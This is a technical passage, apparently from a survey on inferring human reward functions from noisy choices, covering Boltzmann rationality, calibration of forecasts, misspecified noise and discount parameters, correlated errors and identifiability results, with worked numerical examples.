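Plotting the true log-odds against the forecast log-odds then gives a straight line through the origin. Its slope, called the calibration slope, is 1 if the observer assumed the right value of β and below 1 if the assumed value was too high. A researcher can estimate the slope with a logistic regression of the choices on the forecast log-odds.

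In the 200-choice data, a forecast of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41, and the observed frequency of 0.55 has log-odds of 0.20. For the forecast of 0.9, the figures are 2.20 and 1.10. Both ratios are about 0.5, as they would be if the assumed β were twice the true one. The regression gives a slope of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.10 if the choices are independent, so the assumed β could plausibly be from 1.4 to 3.3 times the true one.

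A slope below 1 can also arise when the observer forecasts from a single reward function instead of the full posterior, which makes it overconfident even when β is correct. In the running example, the most probable value, θ = 1, gives log-odds of 1 for an option with one more unit of the feature, while the full posterior gives 0.95. For an option with three more units, θ = 1 gives 3 and the full posterior gives 1.76, so the slope is 0.59. Neglecting uncertainty about the reward therefore makes the slope fall as the options differ more, whereas a wrong β alone gives the same slope everywhere. The 200 choices can't separate these explanations, because nearly all the information about the slope comes from the forecasts of 0.9. The forecasts of 0.6 alone give a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5.

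The formula is exact only if the Q-values don't depend on β. In some models of sequential behaviour, people take their own later mistakes into account when judging an action, so changing β also changes the Q-values.

### Repairing forecasts with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling multiplies the forecast log-odds by one fitted number. With more than two options, it raises each probability to the power of that number and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Multiplying by 0.5 changes the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.75, which match the observed frequencies.

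If the forecasts come from a single reward function, temperature scaling is the same as refitting β with that reward function held fixed. It therefore works well for correcting forecasts but does not correct the posterior over reward functions. In the table above, an observer who assumes β = 2 gives θ = 2 a probability of 0.11. If the true β is 1, that probability should be 0.33, and adjusting the forecasts will not change it. The researcher has to rerun the inference with the corrected β, then test the new forecasts on choices that were not used to estimate the slope.

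A slope of 1 also does not confirm the assumed β. When the scale of the inferred reward is free, it adjusts to offset any error in β, so the slope is 1 whatever value the observer assumed.

### Different noise for different kinds of feedback

A second kind of feedback from the same person limits how far the inferred reward can compensate for a wrong β, because the reward that explains the person's comparisons, for example, must also explain their demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020 treating many kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices from different sets of options, all governed by one reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds this way, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

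Suppose someone favours an option 88% of the time when comparing two finished routes, but only 62% when demonstrating a route with an awkward joystick. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so β is four times as high for comparisons. An observer who uses one β for both, with equal amounts of data, will forecast about 75% for each. These forecasts look calibrated overall but are too low for comparisons and too high for demonstrations. Testing calibration separately for each kind of feedback would expose the error.

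Papers differ in whether they use the same β for every kind of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same β in the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *MAVRL* (2026) uses separate coefficients to simulate preferences and demonstrations.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating β separately is worth the effort. They used 10×10 grid worlds with tiles of four colours, and the reward function gave each colour a weight. To fix the reward's scale, they normalised the four weights to a vector of length 1. They considered 1,000 possible reward functions. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or chose when to stop a moving robot.

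To estimate β, the researchers told each simulated person which reward to pursue. This left β as the only unknown in the likelihood, so they chose the value that made the feedback most probable. They used four rewards with five pieces of feedback for each, and the average error in β was about 0.05. They then inferred a new, hidden reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better policies than the common default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true value.

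Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If someone's choice earns d less reward than the best option, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−βd). When d = 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 but 0.007 at β = 5, so one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. Assuming too low a β mostly leaves the posterior wider. Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern with QVIRL when they tested every combination of four true and four assumed values of β. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best action most accurately when they assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. This advantage shrank as they added demonstrations.

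Underestimating β can still harm coverage. If the true β and θ are both 1 and the observer assumes β = 0.5, then with enough data the posterior will settle on θ = 2, which gives the correct choice probabilities. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this by fixing the length of the weight vector. When they underestimated β, the inferred weights were still further from the true ones, although the resulting policies were about as good. Their explanation is that adding a constant to the reward can leave behaviour unchanged. Another possible reason is that averaging unit vectors over a wide posterior gives a vector that points in roughly the right direction but is too short.

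In their study with real people, seven participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding if the participant did nothing. Participants could take as long as they liked over comparisons. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the data for the other four. The fitted β gave significantly better policies than β = 1 when the system learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not when it learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants already answered close to optimally. The benefit was clearest when the system chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

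The 35 trials came from seven people, but the tests appear to treat the trials as independent. If each person's five trials had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the standard errors would be 1.3 times as large. The result for demonstrations would then not be significant at the 5% level, but the result for choosing between kinds of feedback still would be. The study measured the quality of policies, so it doesn't show whether fitting β improved the calibration of the reward posterior.

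Fitting β helped with the choice of feedback because noise affects how much the observer can learn from each kind. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated people were careful, but comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative actions, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both of which reveal something about the reward. An observer with the wrong β may therefore request a less informative kind of feedback as well as misinterpret the feedback it receives.

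### Noise that varies between people and choices

Assigning someone a known reward is often impractical. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, showed that if several people share the same rewards, their choices alone reveal the ratios between their β values. If one person prefers an option 88% of the time and another prefers it 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the more consistent person's β is twice as high. This inference requires shared rewards, because otherwise the more consistent person might have the same β but care twice as much about the choice.

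Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, also assume one reward function for everyone, but let β depend on traits such as age and education. They write β as a weighted sum of functions of these traits and fix one weight at 1, because otherwise doubling every weight and halving the reward would give the same choices. They tested the method on choices simulated from their own model. Their 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value in about 95% of cases with 600 comparisons, and in 92% to 94% of cases with 200 or 400.

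On real data, the estimates of β are hard to interpret because the model assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Someone whose tastes differ from the majority's will often choose options that have a low reward under the shared function. The model will give that person a low β, although they may be choosing carefully by their own reward function.

Noise can also depend on the difficulty of the choice. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so a driver can be more error-prone at a complicated junction than on an empty road. But under this model, a person whose choices look random in some state may be confused there or may value the options equally. If β can take any value in every state, choices from that state alone can't distinguish these explanations.

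Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison used to train a language model. A second language model estimates the probability D that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where c is a threshold and k controls how sharply β drops around it. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and an answer with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05. In their experiments, models trained this way preferred unbiased answers more often than models trained with a constant β, even though most of the training labels favoured the biased answer.

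This method is useful for deciding how much weight to give an answer, but it doesn't provide forecasts that a researcher could test for calibration. Because β depends on which answer the person gave, the probabilities of the two possible answers need not add up to 1. If the unbiased answer's reward is 2 units higher and β takes the two values above, the probabilities are 0.87 and 0.48. A forecaster needs a β that depends only on what is known before the person answers.

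### Errors that persist

A misunderstood instruction, tiredness or a habit can affect a whole run of choices, but the Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent. Suppose the errors in any two of a person's 20 choices have a correlation of 0.2. By the earlier formula for correlated choices, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be with independent errors. The 20 choices therefore carry about as much information as four independent ones (20/4.8), and a posterior that treats them as independent has intervals too narrow by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. If the posterior is roughly normal and the prior has little influence, intervals meant to contain the true reward 90% of the time will contain it about 55% of the time.

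Adding more correlated choices from the same person makes coverage worse. If the correlation is ρ, the information in that person's choices can never exceed that of 1/ρ independent choices, which is five in this case. The posterior keeps narrowing as if the choices were independent, so after 200 choices its 90% intervals would contain the true value about 20% of the time.

The same problem affects estimates of β. Liu and colleagues applied their method to PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons and treated these as independent. They found that fluent English raised β by 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.014. But each person contributed more than 20 comparisons on average, and some comparisons share an answer. If each person's comparisons had a correlation of 0.2, the intervals would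 be more than twice as wide, and this one would include zero. The larger effects, such as 0.283 for people aged 55 to 64, would remain significant.

Researchers can look for persistent errors by testing people in several sessions. If choices within a session agree more often than similar choices made a week apart, something other than a stable reward is affecting them. This comparison misses habits that last longer than a week. To detect those, researchers have to change the situation so that the habit and the reward would lead to different actions.

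### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan built a model of errors that persist within a person. Instead of drawing each action separately, it draws a whole policy, π, which the person then follows throughout. Policies with higher expected return J(π) are more probable:

p(π) ∝ p₀(π) exp(β J(π))

The Boltzmann policy distribution uses a base distribution, p₀, that describes how people would behave if rewards made no difference. Under p₀, each person has fixed action probabilities in each state, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter α sets how consistent people are. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly used α = 0.2, which makes most people strongly favour a few actions in each state.

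The effect is easy to calculate for a commuter with two equally good routes. After n trips, n_A of them by route A, the probability of taking A next is

(n_A + α) / (n + 2α)

If someone who is indifferent between the routes has taken A four times, the policy distribution gives a 4.2/4.4, or 95%, chance that they will take A again, whereas the ordinary Boltzmann model stays at 50%. Repetition is also weaker evidence of a preference under the policy distribution, because an indifferent person has a 37% chance of taking A four times in a row, compared with 6% if each trip is an independent choice.

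For larger problems, Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy. They simulated 50,000 such policies and trained a second network on the results to predict each action from the earlier ones. They tested the second network on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and each recording lasted about three minutes.

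In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other players, although it used no human data before each game. Setting α = 1, which models people as less consistent, gave worse predictions.

Two details make the comparison less one-sided. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model that learned from each player's past actions but did not use the reward also scored well, largely by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these actions, the Boltzmann model improved and the model without rewards did poorly, but the policy distribution still beat both. They also set β = 10 for the Boltzmann model and the policy distribution because noisier policies scored almost nothing in the game, and did not fit β to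 the players. The Boltzmann model might have done better with a fitted β, but it still could not have learned a player's habits during the game.

Laidlaw and Dragan expect the policy distribution to also improve reward inference, but they left this to future work. Their results are for forecasts with a known reward, so they don't show that a reward posterior based on the model would have good coverage.

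### Correcting an overconfident posterior

A hierarchical model gives each person their own β, drawn from a population distribution that the observer estimates at the same time. A person's estimated β is close to the population average when they have made few choices, and moves towards the value their own data suggest as the number of choices grows. The model can also include a separate error for each session to account for noise that persists within a session.

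Treating β as unknown lets the posterior include uncertainty about the reward's scale. Suppose the observer in the running example considers β = 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely, and the person chooses A 88% of the time. β = 1 with θ = 2 and β = 2 with θ = 1 both predict this rate, so the posterior will stay evenly split between θ = 1 and θ = 2 however many choices the person makes. An observer with a fixed β would become certain of one of them. The even split comes entirely from the prior, so the priors on β and the reward need support from other data, such as choices under an assigned reward.

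A tempered likelihood is a simpler remedy for correlated errors. The observer raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R)^η P(R)

If the person chooses A 15 times out of 20, treating the choices as independent gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.74 and 0.21 for θ = 0, 1 and 2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 choices carry about as much information as four independent ones, so η should be about a fifth. Tempering with η = 0.2 gives a posterior of 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33, the same as if the person had chosen A three times out of four. Tempering makes the observer less sure without changing which θ fits the choices best, whereas lowering β would have changed the best-fitting θ.

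A single tempering power can't suit every part of the reward if errors are correlated for some features and independent for others. Tempering also changes only the posterior, so the observer still needs a model of how errors in held-out choices are related to forecast several of those choices jointly.

Robust variance estimates measure the effect of correlation from the data. For a single unknown such as θ, the usual variance is 1/H, where H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The robust version is

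variance = J / H²

The researcher finds J by calculating how strongly each session's choices pull the estimate up or down, squaring these pulls and adding them up. If the choices are independent and the model is right, J is approximately equal to H and the formula gives the usual variance. With 20 choices per session and a correlation of 0.2 between them, J is about 4.8 times H, so the intervals become about 2.2 times as wide. The researcher doesn't need to know the correlation in advance, but does need many sessions to estimate J well. If the reward is one person's, these must be separate sessions with that person.

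A robust variance corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. If someone has θ = 2 and β = 1, and the observer assumes β = 2, the estimate will approach 1 as the data grow. The interval will shrink around 1, and its coverage of the true value will fall to zero.

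## When different reward functions predict the same choices

When nothing fixes the scale of the reward, the forecasts can't reveal a wrong β. Much larger errors can also go undetected, including one that reverses a person's preferences. The general issue is identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would identify the true reward function or only a set that contains it.

### The prior settles what the choices can't

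For two reward functions, Bayes' rule gives

P(R₁|D) / P(R₂|D) = [P(D|R₁) / P(D|R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)]

If R₁ and R₂ give the same probability to every choice the researcher could observe, the likelihood ratio is always 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however many choices the researcher observes. The posterior can still have correct coverage, but only if the prior odds match how common the two reward functions are in the population.

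In the running example, A has one more unit than B of a feature worth θ, and the log-odds of choosing A are βθ. So far β has been positive, but a negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the worse option. A person with β = 1 and θ = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a person with β = −1 and θ = −1.

Suppose an observer believes that β is either 1 or −1, and that θ is as likely to have any positive value as the matching negative one. The probability that the observer gives to β = −1 then doesn't affect the distribution of βθ, so it doesn't affect any forecast, single or joint. If someone chooses A 73% of the time over thousands of choices, an observer who began with a 1% probability of β = −1 will be 99% sure that this person likes the feature, while an observer who began at 50% will be 50% sure. Both observers will get the same result on every score, rank histogram and betting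 test.

If 1% of people choose this way, the 99% is calibrated and the 50% is far too cautious, but if half of them do, the 99% is badly overconfident. Hardly anyone would take a negative β seriously, but they would dismiss it because of what they know about people in general, not because of this person's choices.

### Equivalent reward functions

In decisions with several steps, different reward functions can predict the same choices without any strange value of β. One way to produce such a pair is potential shaping. Let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a, and let Φ assign any number to each state. Then

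R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping works like a loan that the person receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. It lowers Q*(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences between the actions' Q*-values stay the same, and so do the Boltzmann probabilities. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

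Another way is to move reward between the possible outcomes of one action. If an action can lead to either of two states, raising the reward for one and lowering it for the other can leave the average unchanged, and only the average affects the Q-value.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, moving reward between outcomes, multiplying by a positive number, or a combination of these. If people are Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, an observer with unlimited data can determine everything about the reward function except shaping and the movement of reward between outcomes. The observer can therefore rank all policies correctly without identifying the exact reward function.

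That guarantee holds only in the environment where the person made the choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but that nothing guarantees its transfer to a new one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of how badly transfer can fail. On a slippery grid, a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while a second gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, with all the signs reversed for moves to the left. A step to the right is worth 1 on average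 under both, so the person goes right under either reward function. On dry ground, where only the straight moves happen, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

### A reward function for any behaviour

So far we have assumed that the behavioural model is correct. If it is wrong, its forecasts may still never fail when the reward functions are unrestricted and there is only one environment. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function, and that such a reward function can be constructed in two steps.

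1. Set Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) / β, where π(a|s) is the probability with which the person takes action a in state s. Then exp(βQ(s,a)) equals π(a|s). These probabilities already add up to 1, so the Boltzmann formula returns the person's own policy.
2. Rearrange the Bellman equation to find the reward: R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′).

For a given reward function the Bellman equation has only one solution, so these Q-values are the optimal ones for R.

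Suppose a driver takes the scenic road 60% of the time and the motorway 40%. The scenic road leads to a café, where the driver stops 80% of the time. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the construction gives:

| Choice | Frequency | Q-value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Scenic road | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| Stop at the café | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Drive past | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

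The scenic road's reward is −0.51 − 0.9 × (−0.22) = −0.31. The calculation doesn't depend on why the driver behaves this way. This reward function would reproduce the frequencies equally well whether the driver was comparing how enjoyable the routes are, rolling dice or following the car in front.

An observer whose prior allows every reward function will eventually forecast held-out choices from the same environment accurately, even if the behavioural model is entirely wrong. A check of these forecasts may fail while data are scarce, but it will pass with enough data.

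A reward function that depends only on the current state can't reproduce a habit of repeating the last choice, and testing calibration separately on choices that follow an A, as described earlier, would reveal this failure. But if the observer then adds the previous choice to the description of the state, they can find a reward function that rewards the person for repeating themselves, and its forecasts will pass that test too.

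The inferred reward can still be badly wrong. Suppose someone values three options at 10, 9 and 0. They pick one of the three at random 30% of the time and otherwise take the best, so their choice frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers rewards of −0.22, −2.30 and −2.30. The observer predicts the choice frequencies perfectly but believes that the option worth 9 is as bad as the one worth 0.

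This mistake would also affect a bound on policy loss. On the normalised scale, where random choice loses 1, always taking the option worth 9 actually loses 0.27 and always taking the option worth 0 loses 2.73. The observer calculates a loss of 1.5 for both policies, and more data will only make the observer more confident in that figure.

### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

The observer in this example at least identified the best option. Skalse and Abate worked out when that will happen. They suppose that the person follows one behavioural model, while the observer assumes another and has unlimited data. The observer then settles on a reward function that, under the assumed model, produces the person's actual policy.

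For an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model, they prove two results:

- The inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one if and only if the person gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often.
- The inferred reward always ranks all policies correctly if and only if the person is Boltzmann-rational as well, so that only β can be wrong.

The person who picks at random 30% of the time meets the condition for optimal policies but not the one for rankings. If the observer instead assumes perfectly optimal choices, the model is not robust to any misspecification.

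These results require the observer to know how the person discounts the future and how actions lead to new states. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about either, no standard model guarantees even the right optimal policies. The exception is that a wrong discount rate does no harm where actions don't affect what happens next.

Suppose a traveller chooses between a direct route with reward 0 and a two-leg route with reward r₁ for the first leg and r₂ for the second. With β = 1, the log-odds of taking the two-leg route are r₁ + γr₂. The traveller has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and takes the two-leg route 73% of the time, so r₁ + 0.9r₂ = 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 looks for rewards that satisfy r₁ + 0.95r₂ = 1. One solution is r₁ = −37 and r₂ = 40, which predicts the traveller's choices perfectly under the assumed γ. But under the traveller's actual γ, these rewards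 make the two-leg route worth −37 + 36 = −1, so they favour the direct route, which the traveller likes less.

In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. They prove that any error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one. They note that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so errors in the discount rate are likely in practice.

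These are worst-case results, which a single counterexample can establish. For the traveller, the inferred two-leg route is worth 1 − 0.05r₂ at the true discount rate, so the recommendation changes only if r₂ is above 20. If the observer's discount rate were wrong by 0.001, r₂ would have to be above 1,000, and r₁ would have to cancel almost all of it. A prior that makes such rewards very improbable removes most of the danger from small errors, but this protection depends on how well justified the prior is.

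Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in the policy itself. If θ = −0.1, a person chooses A 47.5% of the time. If something unrelated to the reward, such as a slight preference for the button on the left, raises this to 52.5%, the observer will infer θ = 0.1, which has the wrong sign. Requiring every reward function to have the same size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from a part that doesn't affect choices, such as a constant.

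When the frequency is uncertain only because there are few choices, a Bayesian observer with a correct posterior will give some probability to both signs of θ. But if the button preference is real and the observer's model leaves it out, more data will make the observer certain of the wrong sign.

### When the behavioural model is unknown too

Assuming the wrong behavioural model is risky, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't instead infer the model and the reward together without further assumptions. They call the behavioural model a planner, which is any function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π.

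Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore could not rule out any reward function. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that for any policy a system then adopts on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

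The theorem is unsurprising on its own, because some of these planners are absurd. The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They list three degenerate pairs, illustrated here with a commuter who always takes the slower of two routes:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the commuter |
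|---|---|---|
| Always outputs π | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts mechanically |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | Hates everything they do and always does it |

Their argument that simplicity favours these pairs has three steps. In any compatible pair, applying p to R generates π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more lines of code than π, so it is close to the minimum complexity. A sensible pair has to contain more information than π does, including the strength of each of the person's biases and which of their actions count as mistakes.

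A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable. Both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so by Bayes' rule, observing more behaviour never changes that ratio.

Simplicity also does little to separate a sensible pair (p, R) from its reversal (−p, −R), because the two differ only by two minus signs. In the reversal, the person has the opposite values and acts against them. This is a general form of the β = −1 problem.

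The no-free-lunch theorem has a full proof. The result that degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the sensible pair the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign. They only conjecture that sensible pairs are much longer, based on informal evidence such as the disagreement between people, and between cultures, about what counts as rational.

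Obvious fixes don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but other degenerate pairs could divide the complexity more evenly and still qualify.

The argument doesn't apply to an observer who fixes the behavioural model in advance, as most Bayesian methods do, but the observer can't fully test this assumption against the choices.

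People routinely judge what others want and where those others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that a minimal set of these, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

Some modest assumptions narrow the possibilities a lot. Assuming that β is positive removes the reversed preferences in the running example. The Skalse and Abate theorem shows that a Boltzmann observer that knows the discount rate and the transition probabilities can find the optimal policies, assuming that people take the best action most often and every action sometimes. Both assumptions seem reasonable for simple, familiar choices. They are less reliable where people are systematically mistaken, and they don't determine how much worse one option is than another,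 which a calibrated reward posterior has to get right.

### Restricting the reward function

A held-out check is better at detecting a wrong behavioural model when the reward function has fewer free parameters than the behaviour it has to fit. In a grid with 64 states and five actions, a policy has 256 independent probabilities, four per state, because the five in each state must add up to 1. A reward for every state and action has 320 parameters, which can fit any such policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of four features, four weights have to fit all 256 probabilities, so a wrong behavioural model will usually fit visibly badly.

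Suppose the three options worth 10, 9 and 0 contain 10, 9 and 0 units of one feature. With β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the best option should be θ over the middle one and 10θ over the worst. The person's choices give 2.08 in both cases. No value of θ fits both, so the forecasts will fail however much data the observer has.

The researcher can't tell from the failure alone what caused it. The person may be lapsing at random, or the researcher may have left out a second feature that makes the middle option unattractive. Adding that feature would correct the forecasts in either case, but it would improve the inferred reward only if the person cared about the feature.

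Restricting the reward function can also remove the counterexamples behind the fragility theorems. Skalse and Abate mention reward functions that reward only a single transition. The discount rate then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so inferring them with the wrong rate does no harm. This works only if the true reward function belongs to the restricted set.

### Changing the environment

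Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity about which reward function a person has, if the person's choices follow a model closely related to the Boltzmann model.

Suppose the traveller's true rewards are r₁ = −8 for an unpleasant first leg and r₂ = 10 for the second, with γ = 0.9. The researcher observes the original choice, then a version in which the second leg is closed half the time and the trip ends after the first. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 then has two equations for two unknowns, and solving them gives r₁ = −8 and r₂ ≈ 9.5. In a third version, the traveller must wait one extra step between the legs.

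| Version of the two-leg route | Traveller takes it | Forecast assuming γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 73% |
| Second leg closed half the time | 3% | 3% |
| One extra step between the legs | 52% | 63% |

The original choice alone couldn't distinguish these rewards from r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, under which the traveller would take the two-leg route 73% of the time in every version. The closures make it possible to tell them apart. The extra step then reveals that the discount rate is wrong, because no free parameter is left to compensate for the error. Holding out whole environments therefore tests the behavioural model in a way that holding out choices at random does not.

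This works because the observer assumes that the traveller's reward function and planner stay the same. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that if the planner could be anything, no number of environments would be enough.

### Choices under uncertainty

Laidlaw and Russell showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decisions made without full information can reveal more about preferences than decisions with obvious answers. In their main example, an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If q is the probability of a heart attack given the test results, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The doctor therefore minimises expected loss by treating whenever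 q is at least c.

If the tests were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would treat exactly the sick patients, whatever their value of c, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then reliably estimate c from any number of decisions. When q varies, the point at which the doctor starts treating reveals c. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

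m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of patients whose q is close to c. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better than this formula by more than a constant factor.

The method also works for some doctors who decide badly. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the formula stays the same, with q replaced by a probability based on those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, they can still identify c under an additional smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

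Decisions made under uncertainty also make the behavioural model easier to test. A doctor who treats a patient with q = 0.2 but sends home one with q = 0.3 can't be following the optimal rule for any c. If medical tests were perfect, a doctor who follows that rule and one who ignores moderate risks would make identical decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true relation between test results and heart attacks, and that the doctor minimises expected cost. A doctor who sees all the information would therefore act on the correct q. If the doctor's estimate is wrong, the threshold reflects both what the doctor wants and what the doctor believes.

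### Costs confounded with beliefs

Suppose the doctor overestimates how common heart attacks are, so that their odds for every patient are k times too high. The doctor treats when k × q/(1 − q) is at least c/(1 − c), which puts the threshold at

q/(1 − q) = (1/k) × c/(1 − c)

Suppose a doctor treats patients when q is at least 0.2, which is odds of 1/4. The doctor may have accurate beliefs and c = 0.2, which makes a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Or the doctor may consider the two mistakes equally bad, with c = 0.5, and overestimate the odds fourfold. Both doctors would treat the same patients, so an observer can't tell from their decisions which explanation is right. But a system that acts for the doctor using accurate probabilities should treat from 20% upwards in the first case and from 50% in the second.

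The same confounding arises in movement. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with a continuous response, such as throwing a ball or shooting a hockey puck. It models a person who combines a noisy view of the target with prior beliefs about where targets usually are, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, allowing for unsteady movement. Someone whose throws keep falling short may believe that targets tend to be close, or may dislike the effort of a longer throw.

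Inferring a person's beliefs, noise and costs together used to be very slow, because each candidate set of beliefs and costs requires solving the person's decision problem again. Straub and colleagues trained a neural network to output the best action for any combination of beliefs, noise and costs. Training took ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a typical data set of 60 trials then took ten seconds. On simulated people, the posteriors came close to the true values. The researchers found that prior beliefs and costs can be unidentifiable in such models, and report that their method can help to separate them. A full posterior shows this problem as a ridge, along which a change in belief offsets a change in cost. Fixing the person's beliefs at the true statistics of the task, as some researchers do, hides the ridge and can produce a narrow posterior around the wrong cost.

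Measuring belief separately will shorten the ridge, but collecting more decisions of the same kind won't. The researcher can ask the doctor for the probability of a heart attack as well as the decision, and score the answer with a proper scoring rule so that the doctor has a reason to report the probability honestly. The researcher can then estimate k from the reported probabilities and c from the decisions.

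## Systematic human biases and the tests that can expose them

Short-sightedness can distort an inferred reward much as a mistaken belief can. Suppose someone chooses between resting, which is worth 1 now, and working, which leads to a prize worth 10 later, but is so short-sighted that they give the prize no weight. With β = 1, they rest with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1), or 0.73.

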